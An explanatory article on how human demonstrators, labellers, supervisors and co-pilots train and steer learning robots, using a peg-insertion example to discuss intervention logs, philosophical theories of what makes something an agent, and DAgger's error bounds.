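# Human operators and supervisors in robot learning: who the agent is and whose goals it pursues

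## How people train, correct and steer learning robots

In robot learning, a machine's control program comes from data instead of rules that an engineer writes by hand. People supply much of that data by driving robots through tasks, marking what a robot should have done and taking the controls when something goes wrong. In some systems, they keep sharing the controls for as long as the robot is in use. The resulting robots move in ways that look purposeful, and it is often unclear how much of the purpose belongs to the machine and how much to the people around it.

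### Basic terms

A *policy* is the learned function that maps what the robot observes to what it does next. Santana (2025) explains in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* that engineers find such functions very hard to write by hand, because the program must interpret many sensor readings and turn them into motor commands. Machine learning produces both parts of the program together.

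An *observation* is what the policy receives at one moment, and an *action* is the command it outputs. *I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case, a single-arm robot whose policy receives two camera images, the measured angles of seven joints and the last command to the gripper. Each action consists of a target angle for each joint and a command to open or close the gripper, eight numbers in all. The robot takes 30 actions a second, and each one is a *time step*. An *episode* is one attempt at the task from start to finish.

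*Imitation learning* trains a policy to copy demonstrated actions. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes a version in which a person uses controls connected directly to a robot to move it through a task, such as folding a shirt, while software records the camera images and the robot's state. Driving a robot this way is called *teleoperation*, and the person doing it is an *operator*. Each moment of the recording becomes a training example. The policy predicts the next action from the images and the robot's state, and the training software adjusts the policy's parameters to reduce the difference between that prediction and what the operator did. Researchers call this *behavioural cloning*.

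*Reinforcement learning* uses a score, called the *reward*, instead of an example to copy. For a robot plugging in a cable, the reward might be one point when the plug is fully in and nothing otherwise. Training shifts the policy towards actions that tend to earn more reward over an episode. Santana points out that a human expert typically provides the feedback in both kinds of learning, by scoring the behaviour or demonstrating the task.

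A policy is *frozen* once training stops and its parameters no longer change. It still responds to camera input but no longer learns from it.

When a robot learns by copying demonstrations, a small error takes it into a situation that no demonstration covered, where the policy does worse and the errors pile up. Welte and Rayyes (2025), in *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation*, attribute this well-known problem to a mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the robot encounters when it runs the policy. They survey the usual remedy, interactive imitation learning, in which human teachers correct the policy as it runs.

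### Four human roles

People take part in four main ways, which differ in when the person acts and whether they are still present at deployment, meaning use after training. Robotics papers also use "deployment" for the supervised runs that produce new training data, so a paper can report human involvement "during deployment" even when the goal is a robot that works alone.

| Role | When the person acts | What the person supplies | Present at deployment? |
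|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrating | Before the policy runs | Recordings of the task | No |
| Relabelling | Usually after the policy has run | The right action for situations the robot reached | No |
| Intervening | While the policy runs | Commands that replace or adjust the policy's for a time | Only if someone keeps a supervisor on duty |
| Steering jointly | While the policy runs | Commands that the system combines with the policy's | Yes, by design |

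Demonstration is the oldest way to train learning robots. *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (Yan, Gongye and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a three-stage pipeline: collect a fixed set of demonstrations, train a policy on them, and deploy the policy. The human leaves the control loop after the first stage and influences later behaviour only through the recordings.

In relabelling, the robot runs its policy, perhaps badly, and a person then states what the right action would have been in the situations it reached. Nobody has to carry those actions out. The labeller need not be human. In *Old Experience, New Lessons*, Li, Della Santina and Kober (2026) had later versions of a policy relabel situations from earlier runs, reasoning that the later versions had learned from more human corrections.

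Intervention needs a *supervisor*, a person who watches the robot and may take control. In Yan and colleagues' system, the policy and the human controls run in parallel, but only one drives the arm at any moment, and the supervisor switches between them with a single command. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) distinguishes absolute corrections, in which the person takes over the action, from relative corrections, which adjust the action the robot was going to take. In the two simulated tasks that Ai and colleagues studied, a person pressed a key to interrupt the policy and later to let it resume, and a scripted motion planner worked out the corrective movement in between.

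*Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes *shared autonomy*, or joint steering, as a division of control authority between the operator and the autonomous system. In *SAPS*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried it with a vision-language-action model, a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot motion. At every control step, the policy supplied an action, the person could supply another through a gamepad, and a formula combined the two into one command. One user, who has quadriplegia, worked with the robot arm at home. In assistive uses like this, the person stays involved because the robot is there for them to direct.

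### The peg and the socket

Suppose a robot arm has to fit a peg into a socket, using a policy trained on demonstrations. In one episode of 200 time steps, the policy controls the arm for the first 120. It carries the peg to the socket but lowers it slightly too far to the left, so the peg presses on the rim. At step 121 a supervisor takes over, lifts the peg, centres it and starts it into the hole. The supervisor hands back control after step 160, and the policy pushes the peg in over the last 40 steps.

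The *intervention rate* is the share of time steps in an episode in which a person is in control. If a person controls the robot for 40 of an episode's 200 steps, the rate is 40 / 200, or 20%.

Ai and colleagues gave a real robot arm a similar peg-insertion task. Each attempt took about 24 seconds, or about 720 steps at 30 steps a second. After training on 100 demonstrations, the policy inserted the peg unaided in 7 of 25 trials. People then took over at the points where it failed, and the policy was retrained on their corrections. After four rounds of this, it succeeded in 23 of 25 trials.

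Software can keep a row of data for every step. Here are some rows from the 200-step episode, with words in place of the images and joint angles:

| Step | Observation | Proposed action | Human action | *m* | Executed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Peg in gripper, approaching socket | Move towards socket | None | 0 | Move towards socket |
| 120 | Peg on rim, left of hole | Press down | None | 0 | Press down |
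| 121 | Peg on rim, left of hole | Press down | Lift | 1 | Lift |
| 140 | Peg above rim, left of hole | Press down | Move right | 1 | Move right |
| 160 | Tip of peg in hole | Press down | Press down | 1 | Press down |
| 161 | Tip of peg in hole | Press down | None | 0 | Press down |

The I3L software records the observation, the *proposed action* (what the policy would have done at that moment), the *executed action* (what the robot did), and a label for who was in control. While the person is in control, the software still queries the policy for an action, but the robot does not carry it out. Li and colleagues write a similar record in symbols, as a sequence of observations, robot actions and human actions with an intervention indicator. The human entry is empty whenever the indicator is 0.

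At step 160 the supervisor's command matches the action the policy proposed, and the arm presses down, as it does at step 161. The proposed and executed actions are the same in both rows, so only the human entry and the indicator show that the commands at the two steps came from different sources.

Ai and colleagues also give a separate label to the 15 steps, or half a second of motion, before an intervention. In the peg episode, these would be steps 106 to 120, when the policy was still in control but the supervisor was presumably about to lose patience with it.

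The proposed action at step 140 is the policy's output for a situation that the supervisor brought about. The log does not record where the peg would have been by then if nobody had touched the controls. The entry can also misrepresent the policy, because the I3L arm sometimes holds still while it waits for a new plan. Ai and colleagues warn that these temporary "hold" commands are not valid evidence of what the policy would have done.

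The intervention rate is also less simple than it looks:

- It leaves out watching. The supervisor in the example controls the arm for 40 steps but has to pay attention for all 200. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the time under takeover, although their operators went on supervising throughout.
- It can include time when nobody is touching anything. On their single-arm robot, control stays with the human for half a second after the hand leaves the grip.
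- It varies with the person. When three operators of differing experience supervised the same mug-hanging task, their rates in the first round were 16.1%, 34.6% and 16.4%.
- It means different things in different systems. In the hardware trials that Zhou and colleagues ran, people were active for about 44% of the time when their commands replaced the policy's, and for about 45% when the system averaged the two. The policy had no influence on the arm's motion during those stretches in the first case and an equal share in the second.

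### The work of an operator

Training robots is repetitive paid work. The Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (June 2026) follows Fernando Flores, a "senior robotic pilot" at the San Francisco startup Encord, who can spend eight hours a day making a pair of robot arms pour the same cup of coffee. After each pour, Flores checks for spills, deletes the recording if there are any, tips the coffee back into the pot by hand and starts again, hundreds of times. Encord charges clients up to $1,000 an hour for such data. Other operators, in Mexico, the Philippines and Boston, remotely drive the robot arms at a 100-robot site in Massachusetts. Encord also expects teleoperators to step in when deployed robots make mistakes. In 钛媒体's *日薪120元，我给机器人当“老师”* ("For 120 yuan a day, I am a robot's teacher"), a set of Chinese interviews from October 2026, a 26-year-old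 operator in Beijing describes teaching robots to fold towels, with 15 minutes' rest after every 45 minutes of work. An easy task can yield 200 recordings in an afternoon, while a hard one can take a week. This operator sometimes closes the gripper on nothing without noticing, and the trained robot's gripper now twitches too.

### Which agent, and whose goals?

If the peg is in the socket at step 200, the agent that put it there could be the robot, the policy alone, or the robot together with its supervisor. Santana's textbook uses "agent" for the robot, whose motors the policy controls. The choice among the three depends on what makes something an agent.

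The policy in Ai and colleagues' peg task receives images, joint angles and a gripper reading, none of which specifies a goal. Their larger robots do receive written instructions, such as to pick up a radio and poke its orange button, but a person wrote them. In the peg task, the operators wanted the peg in the socket and recorded themselves putting it there. The policy learned to produce similar movements, and may or may not have acquired the goal as well. The robot in Beijing learned its operator's twitch in the same way, though the twitch served no goal of the operator's.

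## What makes something an individual agent

Engineers tend to use the word "agent" loosely. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook applies it to anything that an observer can view as sensing its surroundings and acting on them, which includes the supervisor, the robot arm and a thermostat. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) list this definition with several others and object that most of them rely on terms such as "sensing", "action" and "goal", which need just as much explaining. They start from a description they hope is uncontroversial: an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. From this they derive three conditions, all of which an agent must meet.

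### Individuality, asymmetry and norms

*Individuality* means that a system is distinct from its surroundings and creates that distinction itself. A living cell does this by constantly rebuilding the membrane that separates it from the water around it. A table, pen, paper, computer and lamp, by contrast, form a "workplace" only because an observer finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues think that people usually call robots agents on similar grounds, because the parts hold together and move as one, and the whole does something its designer finds useful.

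*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is the source of its actions. Barandiaran and colleagues found problems with two simple ways to identify the source. The first is to ask which side supplies the energy, but a gliding bird is still acting when the wind supplies most of it. The second is to look for statistical signs that changes in the system come before changes in the environment, but these signs would differ only for a split second between a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it, because both follow almost the same path.

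Their solution is to look for the side that changes the terms of the interaction. Let *S* be the state of the system, *E* the state of the environment, and *Q* the conditions that govern how they affect each other:

- d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*), under conditions *Q*
- d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*), under conditions *Q*
- Δ*p* = *H*(*S*), for a limited time, where *p* is one part of *Q*

The first two lines are symmetrical, since each side changes in response to both. The third line introduces an asymmetry because, for a while, the system's own state alters some of the conditions. The diver's muscles end the contact with the rock and start the fall. In the peg example, closing the gripper, which the peg cannot do, is a change of this kind because the peg then goes wherever the arm goes.

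*Normativity* means that the system acts according to a norm of its own, by which it can succeed or fail. A planet does not meet this condition, because it cannot fail to follow the law of gravity. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from that person's body, so they meet the first two conditions, but they serve no norm, and Barandiaran and colleagues do not count them as actions. The twitch that the robot in Beijing learned from its operator is a similar case. A kitten warmed by its mother meets the normativity condition, because staying warm serves a norm of the kitten's, but it fails another condition because the mother is driving the interaction. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions, because it produces its own body, does its own swimming and would die without the food.

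Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that a system should not serve as a model of agency if it only satisfies standards imposed from outside, as a program that optimises a fixed function does. If they are right, a reward that an engineer writes for a robot does not by itself give the robot a goal.

### Adaptivity as a fourth condition

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), mostly at Google DeepMind, rework this account for reinforcement learning in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They split the third condition in two. A system must have a goal, and it must pursue that goal by choosing its outputs based on its inputs. They call the second part *adaptivity*.

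In the 2009 definition, a change in behaviour is adaptive only if it helps maintain the processes that make up the system. Abel and colleagues drop this requirement. They also require a system to have a boundary and a goal, but not to produce either itself. Their running example is a thermostat, which has a casing, switches the heating, has a target temperature and responds to the temperature of the room. It would not qualify as an agent under the 2009 definition, because somebody else built it and set its target temperature.

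### Four candidates in the peg example

The table applies the four conditions, using Abel and colleagues' looser wording, to the episode in which a supervisor frees a stuck peg at steps 121 to 160. The policy is frozen during the episode. The "whole training process" includes the operators, their recordings, the software that adjusts the policy and the engineers who run it.

| Candidate | Individuality | Source of its action | Goal or norm | Adaptivity |
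|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Yes, by design: engineers fixed its inputs and outputs | Partly: it proposes an action at all 200 steps but controls the arm at only 160 | Doubtful: no input names a goal, and it keeps proposing "press down" while the peg is stuck | Partly: its output changes with the images, but it does not correct the misplaced peg |
| Policy and arm | Yes: the parts move as one machine | Partly: for 40 steps the commands come from outside | Doubtful: each joint has a target angle, but the policy or the supervisor sets it | Partly: the joints follow new targets, but the peg stays misplaced until someone steps in |
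| Policy, arm and supervisor | Weak: a control link joins them for the length of a shift | Yes: every command comes from inside | Yes: the supervisor wants the peg in the socket and can see that it is not there | Yes: the supervisor notices the error, lifts the peg and centres it |
| Whole training process | Weak: it extends over many people, machines and days, with no obvious edge | Yes for changes to the policy, only indirectly for movements of the arm | Yes, perhaps several: engineers want a high success rate, and operators also want to be paid | Yes: corrections from one round change the policy in the next |

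Including people in the system makes its goal and adaptivity easier to identify, but makes it harder to say what the individual agent is. The policy and the arm have clear boundaries, but it is doubtful that they are trying to insert a peg. The group that includes the supervisor is clearly trying to, but only because the supervisor is, and the supervisor would have the same goal if they were using pliers instead of the robot.

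During the takeover, the policy and arm are roughly in the kitten's position, since someone else is driving the interaction towards a good result. But the kitten has to maintain its body temperature, and the policy and arm have no comparable need.

### The argument that agency depends on a frame

Several cells of the table could have come out differently. Someone who counted any change in output as adaptivity would write "yes" for the policy, and someone who required learning would write "no". Abel and colleagues argue that this happens with all four conditions, so that one can judge whether something is an agent only relative to a *frame*, a set of choices made beforehand about boundary, variables and standards. Their argument runs as follows:

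1. Nobody can ask whether a system is an agent without first saying where the system ends, and most systems have several plausible boundaries. A person using a stick can be an agent with or without the stick.
2. Whether a system is the source of its action depends on which variables the observer includes in a causal model. Abel and colleagues take this point from a causal test for agents by Kenton and colleagues. In the peg log, an observer who leaves out the human action and the indicator *m* will trace the lift at step 121 to the robot.
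3. Any system with outputs fits some goal. A broken thermostat stuck at 20°C behaves exactly like one that aims at 20°C, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. Attempts to infer rewards from behaviour run into the same difficulty, because a reward of zero for everything is consistent with whatever the system does. Telling meaningful goals from empty ones takes a further principle.
4. Whether a system is adaptive depends on which changes in behaviour count. A frozen policy gives different outputs for different images, but always the same output for the same image.
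5. To be an agent is to meet conditions 2 to 4 within a chosen boundary. Agency therefore depends on the frame too.

To support the first premise, Abel and colleagues cite *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019). Jiang starts with a program that plays video games from screen images, which other software shrinks before they reach the program's neural network. An engineer can count the shrinking as part of the environment or as part of the agent. The computer does the same thing either way, but the choice can change the *optimal policy*, the one that would earn the most reward on average.

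A peg version of Jiang's proof, with invented numbers, shows why. Suppose the peg leans left or right in the mouth of the socket. A nudge to the opposite side seats it and earns reward, while any other nudge jams it and earns none. The lean is visible in the full camera images but not after software shrinks them. The peg leans left 90% of the time after a slow approach and 60% of the time after a fast one.

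- If the shrinking belongs to the environment, the agent receives small images and cannot see the lean. Its best policy is to approach slowly and always nudge right, which works 90% of the time.
- If the shrinking belongs to the agent, it receives full images. The best policy on those images is to look at the lean and nudge accordingly, which works every time at either speed. There is no longer any reason to approach slowly.

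Moving the boundary has changed both the best policy and the best achievable score. It has not changed anything the robot does. Jiang points out that the average reward of a fixed policy, from the usual starting positions, is the same wherever the boundary goes, because anyone can measure it by running the policy and counting. No redrawing of boundaries will change how many pegs Ai and colleagues' retrained policy inserted. Jiang's result therefore supports a narrower claim than "the agent changes with the boundary". What changes is the standard of ideal performance. (Abel and colleagues refer readers to Jiang's Proposition 10, which is about a different problem, whether data can confirm an assumption that learning theorists often make. The relevant example is in an appendix.)

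In the same example, an operator who can see which way the peg leans has no reason to prefer the slow approach and may demonstrate fast ones instead. A policy that receives only small images needs the slow approach and will not learn it from fast demonstrations. Jiang shows that in the extreme case an optimal expert's demonstrations can be useless to a learner that receives less information.

### Whether the choice of frame is arbitrary

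Abel and colleagues repeatedly call the choices in a frame "arbitrary", but showing that agency depends on these choices does not show that they are arbitrary. Speed also depends on a frame. A passenger walking forward at 5 km/h inside a train that is travelling at 100 km/h moves at 105 km/h relative to the track. Both the 5 and the 105 are correct, and a simple rule converts one into the other, yet a railway engineer has good reasons to measure speed relative to the track when calculating braking distances. Agency has no such conversion rule yet, and Abel and colleagues leave the mathematical definition of a frame to later work, so the comparison with physics is only an analogy for now.

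The premises support calling the choice "arbitrary" in the sense that the system's behaviour does not settle it, but not in the stronger sense that there is no good reason to prefer one choice to another. Under the premises, at least two *plausible* boundaries or sets of variables give different answers, and an observer who can tell plausible frames from implausible ones already has some reasons for choosing. Abel and colleagues also ask which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and there would be little point in asking this if no principle could be defended.

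Some of the disagreements are also only about the meaning of a word. Two people can disagree about whether a frozen policy is adaptive while agreeing on every fact about it, including that it responds to what the camera shows and does not learn. They are using "adaptive" for two different properties, and they could resolve the disagreement by using a separate word for each.

The premise about causal variables is more serious, but it hardly shows that every choice of variables is equally good. An observer who deletes the supervisor's commands from the log loses the information needed to explain why the arm stopped pressing at step 121.

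Even if judging whether something is an agent requires a frame, the judgement can be the same in every reasonable frame. An unplugged robot arm produces no movements, so no reasonable choice of boundary or variables makes it the source of any. The argument shows at most that the judgement varies between frames for some systems, probably including learned policies under human supervision.

### Ranking frames by how well they predict

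The best-known principle for choosing a frame comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Taking the *intentional stance* towards something means treating it as having beliefs and desires and predicting that it will do what makes sense given them. Dennett contrasts this with the *physical stance*, in which we predict from physical properties, and the *design stance*, in which we predict from how the thing is meant to work. The intentional stance is justified where it is useful. Abel and colleagues suggest that this could become a rule for choosing the frame that gives the best predictions or explanations.

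The rule handles the rock and the broken thermostat fairly well. Saying that the rock wants to reach the bottom of the hill adds no predictions to those we can already make from gravity, and "stuck at 20°C" predicts the broken thermostat's behavior as well as "aims at 20°C" does. The target temperature starts to be useful with a working thermostat, because an observer can use it to predict what will happen when someone opens a window.

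In the peg example, the ranking depends on what one wants to predict. Someone who expects the arm to carry out whatever the policy proposes will be right for the 160 steps without a takeover and at step 160, when the supervisor and the policy both press down. That makes at least 161 of 200 steps predictable without considering the supervisor. Treating the robot and supervisor as one system with the goal of inserting the peg is better for predicting where the peg will end up, because an observer will then expect them to recover if the peg slips or somebody bumps the socket.

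Crediting the policy alone with the goal of getting the peg into the hole works badly when the peg is on the rim, which is when it would be most informative. A system with that goal should lift the peg off the rim, but the policy proposes "press down" at step 120 and still proposes it at step 140, after the supervisor has raised the peg. "Presses down whenever the peg is near the hole" is a simpler and more accurate description. That could change with training. If a retrained policy lifted and centred the peg unaided, from positions that no recording covered, crediting it with the goal would help predict behaviour that the simpler description misses.

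*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) provides some of the mathematics needed to compare boundaries between agent and environment. For a given interface between the two, it defines three models. One predicts observations from actions, another predicts actions from observations, and the third predicts the combined stream of both. Each is the smallest model that predicts as well as possible. The models depend on the choice of interface. If "action" means the action the policy proposes, the second model describes the policy. If it means the action the robot executes, the second model has to cover the policy and the supervisor together, and will probably be larger. These two versions predict different things, so a higher score for one does not show that its boundary is better.

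Once an observer has chosen a question, prediction therefore gives them reasons for choosing a frame. This is a good reply to the charge of arbitrariness, but agency still depends on a frame, which Dennett would accept. *I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk, 2024) explains that Dennett considers it pointless to ask whether a system is *really* autonomous, beyond whether it is useful to treat it that way.

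### Systems that draw their own boundary

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde belong to the *enactive* school, which holds that perceiving and thinking arise from a living body's interaction with its surroundings. Enactivists ask what makes something an individual, a question that Dennett sets aside. If a robot counts as an individual only because an observer says so, then the observer must already be an individual. If a second observer has to identify the first as an individual, and a third has to identify the second, the explanation never ends. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that an agent must be able to distinguish itself from its surroundings without an observer.

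The regress shows only that not every individual can owe its identity to an observer. There is no regress if people draw their own boundaries and then draw some for robots. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whom Barandiaran and colleagues quote, said that an organism owns its identity, while an artefact has it on loan. The regress does not settle whether a borrowed identity is enough for agency, which is the point in dispute.

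The enactive account's test for where an individual's boundary lies is a stronger resource. It defines an individual as a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the rest. In a bacterium, the metabolism builds the membrane, and the membrane keeps the metabolism's chemicals together. Sugar in the surrounding water affects the bacterium but does not depend on it, so the sugar lies outside. A biologist discovers this boundary and could be wrong about it.

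Choosing this test over others is itself a choice of frame, as Abel and colleagues could point out, but it is a choice between general theories of what an individual is. Anyone who accepts the theory can no longer pick the boundary case by case. Tomczyk notes that enactivists do not claim complete independence from the observer either. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often decides whether to describe something as a change in the terms of an interaction or as part of the ordinary back-and-forth, which affects their second condition. They hope for a definition that one could apply to a system almost automatically, and say that theirs does not yet allow this.

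Others in this line of work have continued to look for agency inside the system. Barandiaran's *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025) grounds agency in systems that maintain themselves far from equilibrium, as a cell does by constantly taking in energy. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) observes that many formal approaches model agents from outside, so the result may vary with how much agency the observer assumes. It looks for a mechanism within the system that starts its actions, and leaves aside how a system might set its own boundary.

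### Robots and the stricter standard

By the enactive standard, a frozen policy is not an agent, because it is a stored set of numbers that stays the same whether the peg goes in or the arm breaks the socket. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) came to a similar conclusion about large language models. These models fail on individuality because their activity neither produces nor directly affects them, fail on normativity because they do not generate their own goals, and partly fail on asymmetry because they do not start and sustain their interactions. Barandiaran and Almendros thought it was too early to judge how well robots built on the same technology would succeed, but a frozen vision-language-action model fails on individuality and normativity for the same reasons.

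Learning makes a policy somewhat more like an individual agent, because when people retrain it on their corrections, its mistakes lead to changes in it. But people assess the mistakes, and the policy would have lasted just as long without those changes. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) compares training methods on this point. A system that learns from labelled examples, as in behavioural cloning, neither evaluates its own behaviour nor has its own standards. A reinforcement learning system evaluates the results of its behaviour, but with a reward function that someone else supplied. Some methods generate rewards internally, for instance for getting better at predicting the world, but the paper concludes that autonomy in the full enactive sense "remains unrealized".

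One could object that this requirement is too strict, since people also take many of their goals from others. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as seven capacities that come in degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning, and the autonomy to exercise the other six without outside control. They see little reason to deny that a smart robot vacuum cleaner is a modest agent, and they do not rule out AI systems on the grounds that humans mostly set their goals. The frozen peg policy would rate low even by this measure. It cannot learn, its training by imitation gave it no estimate of how well an action will turn out, and every takeover counts against its autonomy.

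Barandiaran and colleagues answer the objection about borrowed goals by saying that a norm can come from society as long as the individual takes it on, acts on it, and is affected by succeeding or failing. So it need not matter that the goal of inserting pegs came from the operators. But the frozen policy doesn't meet the last condition, because nothing happens to it when it fails.

Rafiee and Sutton ask whether self-maintenance in a machine would mean maintaining its battery level, its hardware or its learned competence. A robot that returns to a charger maintains its battery, but its joints and circuits do not rebuild one another, and they stay more or less unchanged when the power is off. Competence may be a more promising candidate. Barandiaran and colleagues do not restrict agency to living things, and suggest that a habit might be self-sustaining if behaviour maintains the pattern that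 produces it. A robot might come close to this if it lost skills it stopped using and sought out occasions to practise them, but one with a frozen policy cannot, because its skills do not fade.

A human who joins a machine is a living agent, but the combination is not necessarily one. Tomczyk argues that systems made up of a person and a machine can meet all three conditions because of their living parts, without being alive as a whole. The peg team is a poor example. The arm does nothing to sustain the supervisor's body, which keeps functioning after the shift, so the two do not form a network in which each part would run down without the other. A better example would be a person who could eat only with the help of a robot arm and who kept the arm charged and repaired.

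Tomczyk extends the argument to certain groups, which strengthens the case for the fourth candidate. A training run by itself does not sustain anything, but a company that sells robot recordings uses the income to pay operators to make more of them, and it would stop without either the money or the operators. On the enactive test, such a company may have a better claim to be an individual than the robot it helps to train, though by Tomczyk's reasoning that claim would derive from the people who work there.

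## Relabelling: the human supplies the right answers

Skilled operators put a peg straight into a hole, so their recordings rarely show the peg stuck on the rim. A policy that copies them therefore has few examples of what to do when the peg gets stuck. In relabelling, a person supplies these examples by stating afterwards what the robot should have done.

### Compounding error

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, studied the problem in two video games. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. A policy that copied it often got stuck right against an obstacle, because no recording showed how to get out of that position. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a human expert steered. A policy that copied the expert kept falling off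 the track however much data it had, because most of the expert's laps were nearly the same.

Researchers call this pile-up of mistakes *compounding error*.

### DAgger, step by step

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It collects the expert's answers in the situations that the policy itself reaches:

1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a first policy on the recordings.
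2. Run the current policy and save the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of them.
4. Add these pairs of situation and action to all the earlier data.
5. Train a new policy on the whole collection, then go back to step 2.
6. After a set number of rounds, keep the best of the policies.

In the peg episode, the expert would label step 120 "lift", although the robot pressed down. The next policy's training data then includes an example of what to do when the peg is on the rim.

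The expert can also do some of the driving in step 2. At each time step of round *i*, the robot carries out the expert's action with probability *β*ᵢ and the policy's action otherwise. The expert supplies the labels in both cases. The first round usually has *β*₁ = 1, because there is no policy yet, and the value might then halve each round. It has to shrink towards zero because the finished policy will drive alone and must be trained on situations it reaches alone.

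Ross and colleagues often got the best results when the expert controlled only the first round. In Mario, however, halving *β* each round took the character slightly further per stage, 3,030 units out of about 4,250, compared with 2,980 when the expert controlled only the first round. Without the expert's help, the early policies had probably produced too much data of Mario stuck in one place. In the racing game, the policy stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about 1,000 labelled images each.

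### The two bounds

Ross and colleagues compare the methods by how much worse than the expert the learned policy can be. Their bounds use these symbols:

- *T* is the number of time steps in an episode.
- *π*\* is the expert's policy and *π̂* is the learned one.
- *J*(*π*) is the expected total cost of an episode under policy *π*, where each step costs between 0 and 1.
- *ε* is the cloned policy's error rate, the probability that its action differs from the expert's, averaged over the situations in the expert's own runs.
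- *ε*_N is the error rate of the best policy the learner could have chosen, averaged over the situations that came up in all *N* rounds of DAgger.
- *u* is the repair cost, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards and finishes the episode.

For behavioural cloning, the bound is

*J*(*π̂*) ≤ *J*(*π*\*) + *T*²*ε*

and for DAgger it is

*J*(*π̂*) ≤ *J*(*π*\*) + *uTε*_N + O(1)

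where O(1) is a remainder that does not grow with the length of the episode. The DAgger bound holds for at least one of the policies from the *N* rounds, if *N* is roughly proportional to *uT* and each round supplies unlimited data.

For an episode of 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the cloning bound on the extra cost is 100² × 0.01 = 100. If the expert can recover from any one mistake at an extra cost of at most 1, the main term in DAgger's bound is 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1.

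The cloning bound of 100 failed steps rules nothing out here, because no policy can fail more than 100 steps out of 100. The worst case can happen. A policy with an average error of 1% could always get the first step wrong and the other 99 right. If that first mistake is irreversible, all 100 steps fail. If the errors are spread evenly and the first one ruins everything after it, the expected number of failed steps is about 37.

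Using 1% in both formulas favors DAgger, because its policy has to match the expert in a wider range of situations, including the awkward ones that the early policies led to.

### What the repair cost depends on

The repair cost *u* compares two ways an episode could go, with the expert finishing the task in both. If the expert can free a peg from the rim in one step, *u* is about 1. If a clumsier expert needs 20 steps, *u* is about 20, and DAgger's main term rises from 1 to 20 even though the learner made the same mistake. If pressing on the rim cracks the socket, no expert can repair the damage, so *u* can be close to 100 and DAgger's guarantee is no better than cloning's.

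The loss from a mistake that the expert then repairs therefore depends on the expert and the task, not on the learner alone. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, define their version, the recoverability parameter, using only the task and the expert. In Ross and colleagues' version, the learner matters only because the situations it reaches are the ones the bound covers.

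The guarantee for a robot that will work alone therefore depends partly on how well the expert would have recovered from the robot's mistakes. The policy itself can recover only as far as it has learned to reproduce the expert's recoveries, so a low *u* does not measure the policy's own ability to recover.

### How much the labels help

Later theory has narrowed the gap between the two methods. Foster and colleagues analysed cloning with the *logarithmic loss*, a training score that heavily penalises a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. With this loss, the bound on how much worse the cloned policy performs than the expert grows in proportion to *T* instead of *T*². Without further assumptions, no method that consults the expert during training can improve on this in general. The result assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly, and it counts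 data in whole episodes.

Li and Zhang's *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts single labels instead, and labelling regains its advantage. The paper's guarantee favours labelling as long as a label costs much less than *R*/*μ* recorded steps, where *R* is the most reward an episode can yield and *μ* is the repair cost. With *R* = 100 and *μ* = 1, a label could cost ten times as much as a recorded step and still be worthwhile. On several simulated control tasks, the paper's version of DAgger used half as many labels as cloning and did at least as well.

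A robot arm's joint angles vary continuously, so a policy almost never matches the expert's exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proved that the errors of a smooth policy with no randomness can grow exponentially with the length of the episode, even where disturbances would normally die out by themselves. In a simulated system designed to be difficult, doing nothing eventually beat every learned policy. Policies that committed to several actions at a time did better than those that chose only one. The 1% example therefore suits choices between distinct actions, such as "lift" and "press down", better than exact joint angles.

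These theories also assume that the expert's labels are right, but people find it hard to label actions they are not carrying out. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues warn in *HG-DAgger* (2018) that labels are likely to get worse when the person is not fully in control, because the robot seems to lag behind their commands. *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (2021) cites work by Laskey and colleagues in which such mislabelling made DAgger do worse than ordinary demonstrations. This is one reason many robotics teams now let the person take over instead.

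### Relabelling old runs without a person

Robots produce far more experience than people can label. Li and colleagues collected 5,700 samples of human corrections on a tomato-picking robot and 19,200 samples of the robot running its own policy. They used later versions of the policy to relabel earlier runs.

For each situation in an old run, the latest version of the policy proposes a sequence of 16 actions. The software compares this sequence with those proposed by the other versions trained since that run. The comparison requires at least ten versions in all. The software accepts the latest version's actions as new labels up to the first step where the versions disagree too much, and discards the rest.

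Because the versions can all share the same mistake, Li and colleagues let the policy's action be as far from an accepted label as the robot's original action was. For human corrections, they allow only a tenth of that distance in simulation and a hundredth on the real robot.

Both precautions mattered in simulation, where a program that took optimal actions served as the teacher. On a three-piece assembly task, the full method succeeded in 98.9% of attempts when it trained on a fixed dataset. The success rate fell to 9.5% without the agreement check, and to 36.3% with the check but nearly exact copying.

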